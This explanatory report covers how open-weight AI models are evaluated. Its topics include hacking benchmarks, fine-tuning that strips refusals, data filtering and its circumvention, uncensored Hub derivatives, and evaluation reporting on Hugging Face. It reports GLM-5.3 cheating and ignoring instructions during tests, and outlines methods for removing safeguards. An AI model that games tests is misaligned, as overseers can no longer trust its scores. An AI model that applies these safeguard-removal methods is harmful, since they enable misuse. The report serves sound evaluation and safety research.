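In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good at finding and exploiting software bugs. In CAISI's later tests, Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which left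 little room for a difference to appear.

Evaluators can learn more from ten attempts by recording how far the model progressed each time. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5, which was clearer evidence of a gap than Kimi K3's single success. NIST's statistical guidance also recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model to analyse their results.

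The three successes matter more for judging the risk of misuse than the comparison with Mythos 5. They show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes carry out such an attack, and an attacker can keep trying. With a success rate of 30%, five attempts would include at least one success 83% of the time, and even with a rate of 7%, they would about 30% of the time. Real attackers might not get five attempts, however, because a failed one can alert the people who run the network. The simulated networks had nobody defending them, and UK AISI cautions that success there doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

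### Objections to CAISI's methods

Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests or check them for faulty questions. This is a serious weakness, because private and semi-private tests contributed a lot to DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag. The argument for secrecy is that developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, whereas a high score on a public benchmark may partly reflect memorized answers. DeepSeek's model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, so the private tests can't explain the whole gap. As a compromise, CAISI could publish old questions once it has replaced them.

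The choice of comparison models can also affect how a result looks. The institutes that assessed Kimi K3 compared it with the average of several leading American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the ExploitBench scores as 32.2% for Kimi and 76.2% for the American average. The American models are unnamed, so readers can't check whether one exceptional model raised the average.

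CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It said every other candidate either performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Excluding those other models seems reasonable, but a comparison with one model can't support a general claim about Chinese and American prices.

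A broader objection is that CAISI isn't neutral. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. CAISI's evaluations also cover topics with little connection to safety, such as how often people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking.

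CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also runs Chinese models with their developers' recommended settings, and it has published findings that favour them, such as DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. None of this prevents bias in the original choice of benchmarks. The best evidence for CAISI's hacking results is that UK AISI reached nearly the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tasks. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag still needs a similar check by another group.

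### Tests by companies and other governments

At least four outside groups tested GLM-5.3 within about two months of its weights becoming public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its results on 17 September 2026 and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic. In the company's own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks, so this comparison needs independent replication. The finding about GLM-5.3 alone is easier to believe because anyone with enough hardware can check it.

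The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. The number of attacks a model completes at least once tends to rise with the number of attempts, so readers need to know how many attempts were made before comparing this result with another.

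Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions and cheated during Irregular's tests. A model that cheats can pass a hacking test without the skill the test is meant to measure. Evaluators should therefore read the records of successful attempts before publishing a score.

Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The analysis by noze had put the increase at more than threefold.

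Most academic groups could not build a simulated corporate network, but they can still check the official results by downloading a model and running a public benchmark such as ExploitBench on isolated machines. They can also test the model in languages and on subjects that government institutes leave out.

### What developers publish about their own models

Developers of open-weight models usually publish many scores for coding and maths but much less about safety. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusals. It published more about GLM-5.3, including scores on the hacking benchmarks ExploitBench and CyberGym.

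The ExploitBench score in Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 isn't directly comparable with CAISI's scores for other models. Z.ai ran the model in Claude Code, while CAISI used a simpler agent. Z.ai also gave the model credit for every ability it showed on a task in any of three rounds, so the score is at least as high as a single round's would be. To prevent cheating, Z.ai let the model visit only a short list of websites. These are legitimate choices, and publishing them lets other groups run the same test.

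Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are more unusual, because they cover a version of the model that it never released. Only a developer can make this kind of comparison, but others could check it. Moonshot could give UK AISI temporary access to the version with the higher hacking score, and AISI could have it attack the same three networks. With enough attempts, that would show how much protection the removal provided.

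## Evaluating what a model becomes after others modify it

A test of a released model covers only the version its developer published. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and the modified model may refuse fewer requests or be more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, from people who had already downloaded it.

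Most developers publish nothing about this risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading developers. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone deliberately modifies the model. The others may have run such tests without reporting them.

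### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers could make it refuse less. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes follow-up work from 2024 showing that some harmless examples do more damage than others.

The problem also affects newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, which made both substantially less safe, though training on harmful data did more damage. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. For each kind of training, the researchers tried up to 40 combinations of settings and reported the most damaging, so a typical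 harmless project would probably weaken the model less than this.

The fine-tuned models often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), this difference remains easy to read from a model's activations after its refusals have weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces a refusal. Other researchers attribute the weakened refusals more to a few unusual training examples or to overly aggressive training settings. These explanations could all be partly right.

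*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the training examples that weaken a model's refusals can look innocent, so screening the data for toxic text is not enough. Anyone who fine-tunes a model, including safety researchers, should therefore run the same refusal test before and after. If a team trains a model to lie about certain topics and the model also starts answering dangerous questions, a lie detector tested on it may be responding to that change as well as to the lying.

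### Deliberate removal of safeguards

Refusals offer little protection against someone trying to remove them. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had trained to resist modification. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness while keeping at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

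The limit on lost ability matters because a badly damaged model can stop refusing without being much use to an attacker. When the researchers ignored this limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18% in one case. Counting only refusals would have made that model look very dangerous.

None of seven published defences reliably withstood the attacks. One ready-made defended model had a somewhat lower worst-case score, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Smaller experiments on 32-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models showed no sign that size helped.

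Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one update to the weights. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The refusal rate of an unmodified open-weight model therefore helps predict what ordinary users will see, but is of little use for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

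### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expertise in training models and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. The biology version could also search the web.

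They compared the biology version with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
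| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |

The test with long written answers best shows why evaluating only the released version isn't enough. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than the human experts, who got about 20%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the modified model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

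Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and many of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management or giving up too soon. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once.

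OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer before release. The first was whether an attacker could modify the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. An internal advisory group concluded that the modified versions did not reach that level. The second was whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

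The study was much more informative than a refusal test, but it could have underestimated the worst case. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and the study did not include extensive further pretraining on biology. But OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more advanced relative to them than it was. The comparison was therefore more likely to overstate the added risk than to understate it.

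Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI used its own training software and kept the modified weights private. The secrecy is reasonable, but OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release. The hacking results are also out of date as a guide to open-weight models in general, since Kimi K3.1 Pro can now complete an attack on a simulated network without modification.

### Deep Ignorance and filtered training data

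Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. This seemed to have little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well at biology as one would expect from the results of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data was not cut in this way.

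O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They made a list of keywords from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the keywords. The strongest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the data for the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

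The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. It tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to, but less dangerous than, the knowledge needed to build a weapon. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together.

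On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge showed no decline. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

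The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences survived both hostile fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer. An attacker who can find the right paper may not need the model. It is unclear how much better a model that already knows biology would be at finding and combining such papers.

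Ten thousand steps is also not a large obstacle in absolute terms, because the hostile training took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which a private individual could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much real attackers would need to spend.

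O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that hacking may be a harder case. The models O'Brien and colleagues used were also small, were not trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open-weight models of the same size.

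### Later tests of data filtering

More precise filtering seems to help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suppressed the unwanted knowledge while harming other abilities less. The benefit grew with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeatedly trained models to be worse at predicting medical text while the rest of their pretraining continued. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Models with 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens with document filtering alone, 0.23 million with token filtering and 2.09 million with their method.

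That twentyfold improvement over document filtering is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The figure isn't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the topics and measures differ. A model that predicts medical text as well as another may not answer difficult questions about it as well. The method also had side effects, including a larger loss of biology knowledge than document filtering caused.

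The most serious challenge to *Deep Ignorance* comes from a retest of its models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues therefore rewrote the strongly filtered model in an equivalent form and fine-tuned it on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. It reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 58.5% without the rewriting and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They were also able to make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

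Rosati and colleagues' results don't fully support their suggestion that filtering may provide little or no resistance once this is taken into account. On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one. With only three runs of each, that gap could be due to chance, but it could also mean the filtered model had learned the answers without recovering as much of the underlying knowledge. The retest does show that resistance to one kind of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to others. A developer who wants to rely on filtering should invite outside attackers to test it before release.

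### What derivatives inherit and lose

Beyond these experiments on what people could do to a model, the Hub provides evidence of what they actually do. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models and used them to draw family trees, some spanning many generations.

Their results show that derivatives lose much of the information an evaluator would want. On average, the parent's model card is about twice as long as the derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card labelled as automatically generated. A developer's warnings and safety results can therefore disappear after one generation, though people may still need them. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, usually to a more permissive one.

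Derivatives' model cards also tend to list fewer languages than their parents' cards, and the changes are mostly towards English. These labels don't measure what the models can do. A derivative of Qwen labelled "English" can probably still answer in Chinese, and its refusals in Chinese may have changed without anyone checking. An evaluation should include at least some of the parent's languages as well as those on the derivative's card.

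Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more in their labels and documentation than they resembled the parent. People seem to make the same kinds of changes, perhaps because they use the same tools. The study didn't test whether these models also behave alike or share safety problems.

### Derivatives that advertise removed safeguards

Many people publish models specifically because the models no longer refuse requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports a search of the Hub for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The search found 3,471 original models with their safeguards intentionally removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Together, these would be about half a percent of the public models on the Hub at the start of 2026.

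Other counts measure different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 17,104 models from search results that might be uncensored but were unconfirmed. 10a Labs started with 17,727 search results, used GPT-5 to sort them, and discarded 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The count also leaves out models that lost some of their refusals by accident.

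Removing one of these models from the Hub often doesn't make it unavailable, because each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually under other accounts. Three accounts published 52% of the copies. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of those accounts and its models disappeared from the Hub, but other people's copies remained. Hugging Face could reduce the supply faster by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing more than a thousand original uploaders. But the redistributors also convert harmless models, and people could move to other sites.

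An "uncensored" label does not show how safe a model is. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests rather than all of them. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that two models also became more optimistic and used fewer words expressing uncertainty after their refusals were removed.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one of these models, and GPT-5 classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate uses, such as fiction or security testing. Neither figure measures the harm the applications caused.

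### Can you trust the base_model field?

To study a family of derivatives, a researcher must know which models belong to it. Laufer and colleagues relied on the base_model field, which some uploaders leave out. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model for 6.3% of the repositories in its collection, mainly because repackaged models with new names lacked this information. The figure may differ for ordinary derivatives, and it doesn't include repositories that list the wrong parent.

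A researcher can check a claim that one model was derived from another by comparing their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends many random prompts to the suspected derivative, the suspected parent and several unrelated models. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a real derivative should agree with its parent more often than with any unrelated model. If the suspected derivative chooses the same next token as the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the same as the closest unrelated model on 480, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

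The result depends on the choice of unrelated models. If they are all much older or weaker, two good modern models may look related because both often choose the sensible next word. The test also can't easily distinguish a parent from a grandparent or a sibling, since all three resemble the derivative.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows how to test whether one model was derived from another, and the test can work from the suspect model's text alone. Examples seen late in training leave a stronger trace than earlier ones, so if the suspect's text fits the order of the parent's training data better than chance would explain, the suspect probably came from that parent. The tester needs to know that order, so the test is mostly useful to the parent's developer or for models whose training order is public.

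The base_model field is good enough for finding candidates, but a statistical test is better for checking a disputed or important case. Casper and colleagues warn that existing tests work poorly on merged models and when people deliberately hide a model's origin. Checking every possible relationship on the Hub would also take far too many comparisons.

### A sampling plan for one family

Suppose a team wants to know how many derivatives of Qwen3-8B refuse less than the original. It could proceed as follows:

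1. **List the family.** On one day, save the name and commit hash of every fine-tuned model, adapter and merge that names Qwen3-8B as its parent, directly or through another derivative. Search for likely family members with no base_model field and check their origin with a statistical test. Leave out compressed copies, which would count the same model several times.
2. **Divide it into groups.** Put the 50 most downloaded models in one group and test them all, because problems there affect the most people. Put the remaining models that advertise removed safeguards in a second group and everything else in a third. Choose models at random from the last two.
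3. **Test each model.** Ask the same 100 harmful requests and 50 ordinary questions, using each derivative's own chat template. The ordinary questions help identify models that have stopped refusing because they no longer work properly. Call a model "weakened" if it complies with at least ten more harmful requests than Qwen3-8B does.
4. **Repeat the positive results.** Even models that haven't changed will sometimes cross the threshold by chance. If that happened 5% of the time, 300 unchanged models would produce about 15 false alarms. Test every flagged model on 100 new requests and count it only if it crosses the threshold again.

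With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Group | Models in the family | Models tested | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most downloaded | 50 | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Safeguards advertised as removed | 200 | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| All others | 1,750 | 200 | 40 (20%) |

Adding up the tests would give 95 weakened models out of 300, or 32%. That is too high, because the team deliberately tested a large share of the models that advertise removed safeguards. It should instead scale each group's result up to the group's full size:

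(50 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.90 + 1,750 × 0.20) / 2,000 = 27%

The 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points, nearly all of it from the third group. If the team can run more tests, it should run them on that group. The result for the 50 most downloaded models has no sampling error, and the team should report it separately because it is more relevant to ordinary users than the 27% figure.

The team should also run an origin test on 50 randomly chosen models from the list. If all 50 pass, the share of wrongly listed models is probably below 6%. Separately testing the 20 most downloaded compressed copies would show whether compression changes refusals.

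The work is manageable for a university group. At 16 bits per weight, each full model takes up about 16 GB, so storing 300 of them would take nearly 5 TB. Adapters are much smaller, and the team could delete each model after testing if it keeps the hashes and responses. Since many uploaders will be unknown, the team should run the models on an isolated machine.

### Should the worst case or the added risk decide a release?

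The plan above measures what has already happened to a model, but a developer has to decide about release beforehand. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss represent two standards for that decision. Under a worst-case standard, the developer withholds the model if an attacker could make it more dangerous than some limit. Under an added-risk standard, the developer asks how much more an attacker could do with it than with models already available.

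The case for the added-risk standard is that withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one, and it still deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. A worst-case test can also exaggerate the practical danger, because few people have a million dollars and the skill to retrain a large model. Of the modified models that 10a Labs counted, 41% had only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

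But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the added-risk standard can allow small increases in risk to add up to a large one. Suppose developers agree that a score of 80% on some biology test would be unacceptable, and the best open-weight model scores 50%. If each new release scores three points higher than the last, the tenth will reach 80%, though none of the ten will have added much risk by itself.

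Two models with the same score can also differ in risk, because one that runs on a laptop is more useful to many attackers than one that needs a server. Estimates of added risk depend on which versions are compared, too. A developer could compare its model at its worst with rivals that have had no extra training, as OpenAI did, or make the opposite mistake and compare its own released version with a rival's most dangerous derivative. Casper and colleagues think it is still uncertain how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

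A worst-case limit makes more sense for harms that could kill large numbers of people, because one dangerous model already existing doesn't justify publishing another that is easier to use. Below that limit, added risk is the better guide, since almost any capable model can help someone do something bad. Both standards require the developer to measure what the model can do after hostile training. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts before release, as with Kimi K3, can't make that measurement. Developers who want an independent measurement need to let evaluators fine-tune the model before the weights are published.

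## Publishing evaluation results on the Hub

Many people choosing a model look at its Hub page but never read papers about it. To publish comparable test scores on the Hub, Hugging Face ran the tests itself from 2023 to 2025, and since February 2026 it has let anyone add results to a model's page.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in summer 2023, and it soon became the standard ranking for open models, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. Anyone could submit a model. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which describes a similar leaderboard for Portuguese, reports that Hugging Face ran the submitted models on its own machines with a modified copy of EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Hugging Face says it evaluated more than 11,000 models in total.

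Every model went through the same set-up, so developers could not improve their scores by choosing favourable settings. A user's copy of the results table on Hugging Face lists each model's full commit hash and numerical precision, and Hugging Face published a file of detailed results for each model.

The common set-up could not stop people from training on the test questions. By 2024, popular fine-tuning datasets contained questions from GSM8K and from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so some developers may have trained on them without knowing it. Others merged several high-scoring models and submitted the result, which could have the same problem if any of the original models did. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that in June 2024 Hugging Face switched to six new benchmarks that it hoped would be harder to game.

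The leaderboard also contained unintentional errors. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its scoring program had rejected correct answers to a set of hard maths problems because of how the answers were formatted. It re-evaluated 3,751 submissions, which raised the average maths score by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Testing every model with the same set-up makes their scores comparable, but it also means that any mistake in the set-up affects every model.

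Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Its tests had become outdated as models learned to reason at length and use tools, and the company worried that the ranking would encourage developers to work on the wrong things.

### How Community Evals works

The replacement, which Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) introduced on 4 February, collects scores that other people have measured. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes the process:

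1. **The benchmark's maintainer defines the test.** They add a file called eval.yaml to the benchmark's dataset repository. It lists one or more tasks and can specify the questions, the prompt and the scoring method. For Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the file tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Hugging Face must also approve the benchmark.
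2. **Someone tests a model and writes down the score.** The score goes in a small text file in the model repository's .eval_results folder. Only the dataset, the task and the score are compulsory.
3. **They submit the file.** The model's developer can add it directly. Anyone else opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the developer can accept or reject.
4. **The Hub displays the score.** It appears on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard, even while the pull request is still open.

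Each score can carry several badges:

| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| verified | The test ran on Hugging Face's Jobs service with the Inspect harness |
| community | The score comes from a pull request that the developer has not yet merged |
| source | The entry links to logs, a paper or another source |
| leaderboard | The entry links to the benchmark's ranking |

### Who can remove a score, and what the badges prove

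A developer can remove a score from the model's page by closing the pull request. Developers need some protection against invented scores, but they can also use this power to remove accurate scores that embarrass them. A benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard, which also removes its results for that benchmark from the model's page. Closed pull requests normally stay in the repository's history, so a reader could find the missing score, but most wouldn't think to look. Evaluators should therefore keep the full results somewhere they control and link to them from the Hub entry.

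The "verified" badge is useful evidence that someone ran the test. But a team can't earn it for results produced on its own GPUs, however careful the work, or for a benchmark that needs a harness other than Inspect. The badge also doesn't show that the model had never seen the questions, and Hugging Face admits that the new system won't stop developers from training on test sets.

Scores copied from a model's own card can carry a "community" badge, which readers could easily mistake for a sign of independent testing. For example, nielsr, a member of Hugging Face's staff, used the automated pull request *Add community evaluation results for SWE-BENCH_VERIFIED* to add scores from the model's card, and these would carry the badge while the request was open. Readers can follow the source link to find out who did the testing. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains that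 they can also check a whole leaderboard by downloading its entries, each of which has a "verified" field and a source.

Leaderboards also leave out derivatives by default. This makes them easier to read, but a visitor won't see how a popular fine-tuned version compares with its parent unless they change the filter or the benchmark's maintainer has changed the default.

### Llama 4 and the missing model revision

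The results file has an optional field for the dataset's revision but none for the model's. An episode from April 2025 shows why the missing model field matters.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick that month and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place. But it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned to appeal to human voters, and the weights on the Hub were a different version. Meta's announcement used the word "experimental", but many readers missed it. When the Arena tested the released weights, they ranked around 32nd.

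Both versions were called "Llama 4 Maverick", so readers could not tell from the name which one had earned the score. A commit hash could have identified it. Meta had no public hash for the experimental version, so a missing hash would have shown readers that they could not download the ranked model.

Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the Arena before the release, according to a passage from *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Willison quotes. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. If each measured score had a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 equal models would appear about 20 points better than it was. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the Arena had silently removed 205 models, although it had officially retired only 47, and that this affected open models most. Some of the researchers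 behind the paper disclosed that they had submitted competing models to the Arena.

A score in a model's repository on the Hub can stay in place after the developer replaces the files it was measured on, and readers will naturally assume that it belongs to the new files. Until Hugging Face adds a field for the model's revision, evaluators can put the commit hash of the version they tested in the free-text notes.

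### Every Eval Ever

A short results file has little room for everything that affects a score. Every Eval Ever is a shared format for the full record. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe its five parts:

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
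| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the score came from a run or a publication |
| Model | The model's name and the provider or engine that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, number of samples and similar choices |
| Results | The score, its possible range, its uncertainty, and whether higher or lower is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | The prompt, response and score for each question |

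Software converts results from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness into this format. The EvalEval Coalition keeps the records in a public dataset on the Hub. The dataset had grown to about 229,000 results by the time the coalition published *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. If two records conflict, the dataset includes both.

Batzner and colleagues checked published results by rerunning 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and comparing the individual answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official answers from a Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs used different questions. Neither cause could have been identified from the average scores alone.

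A second tool copies scores from the dataset to model pages. It first checks the repository and open pull requests for existing scores and flags any that conflict. It submits nothing until the user has reviewed the list and typed "OPEN PRS". The entry on the model's page then links back to the full record. So far, the tool supports only MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. On the coalition's own site, a "verified" checkmark means only that an organisation submitted the data through its official Hugging Face account.

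Results can be in a good format and still be incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) analysed about 102,000 results, mostly from this dataset. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or token limit. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and developers none.

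Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the comparisons (94 of 181). A single score on a model's page is therefore weak evidence, even if nobody has disputed it.

### How much safety evaluation appears on model pages

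Capability scores are much more common than detailed safety results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on the Hub. More than 90% gave evaluation metrics, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often only superficially. The share mentioning safety evaluation is probably lower across the whole Hub, because many derivatives have short or automatically generated cards.

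Some well-known models have also had gaps in their published safety results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found no safety evaluation in DeepSeek-V3's model card. *EvalCards* (2025) reports that the developer of an OLMo 2 model gave a single average over six safety datasets, which could hide a serious weakness on one dataset behind good results on the other five.

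Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied a wider range of documents, including 186 reports that developers published when they released open or closed models. They scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and harmful content, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The comparison favors outside evaluators because the researchers found their evaluations by searching for studies of these subjects. It also leaves out tests of dangerous capabilities such as biology. Even so, 0.77 is low. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often go ahead only if they help the business or the law requires them.

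Community Evals had not closed this gap in its first weeks. In March 2026, OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* covered 11 approved benchmarks for maths, coding, knowledge, vision, agents and language, but none for safety. A results file must refer to an approved benchmark, so evaluators could not use the file to report how often a model refused harmful requests. A maintainer wrote in *New Benchmark Dataset*, Hugging Face's discussion for proposing additions, that the company was limiting the number of benchmarks for now.

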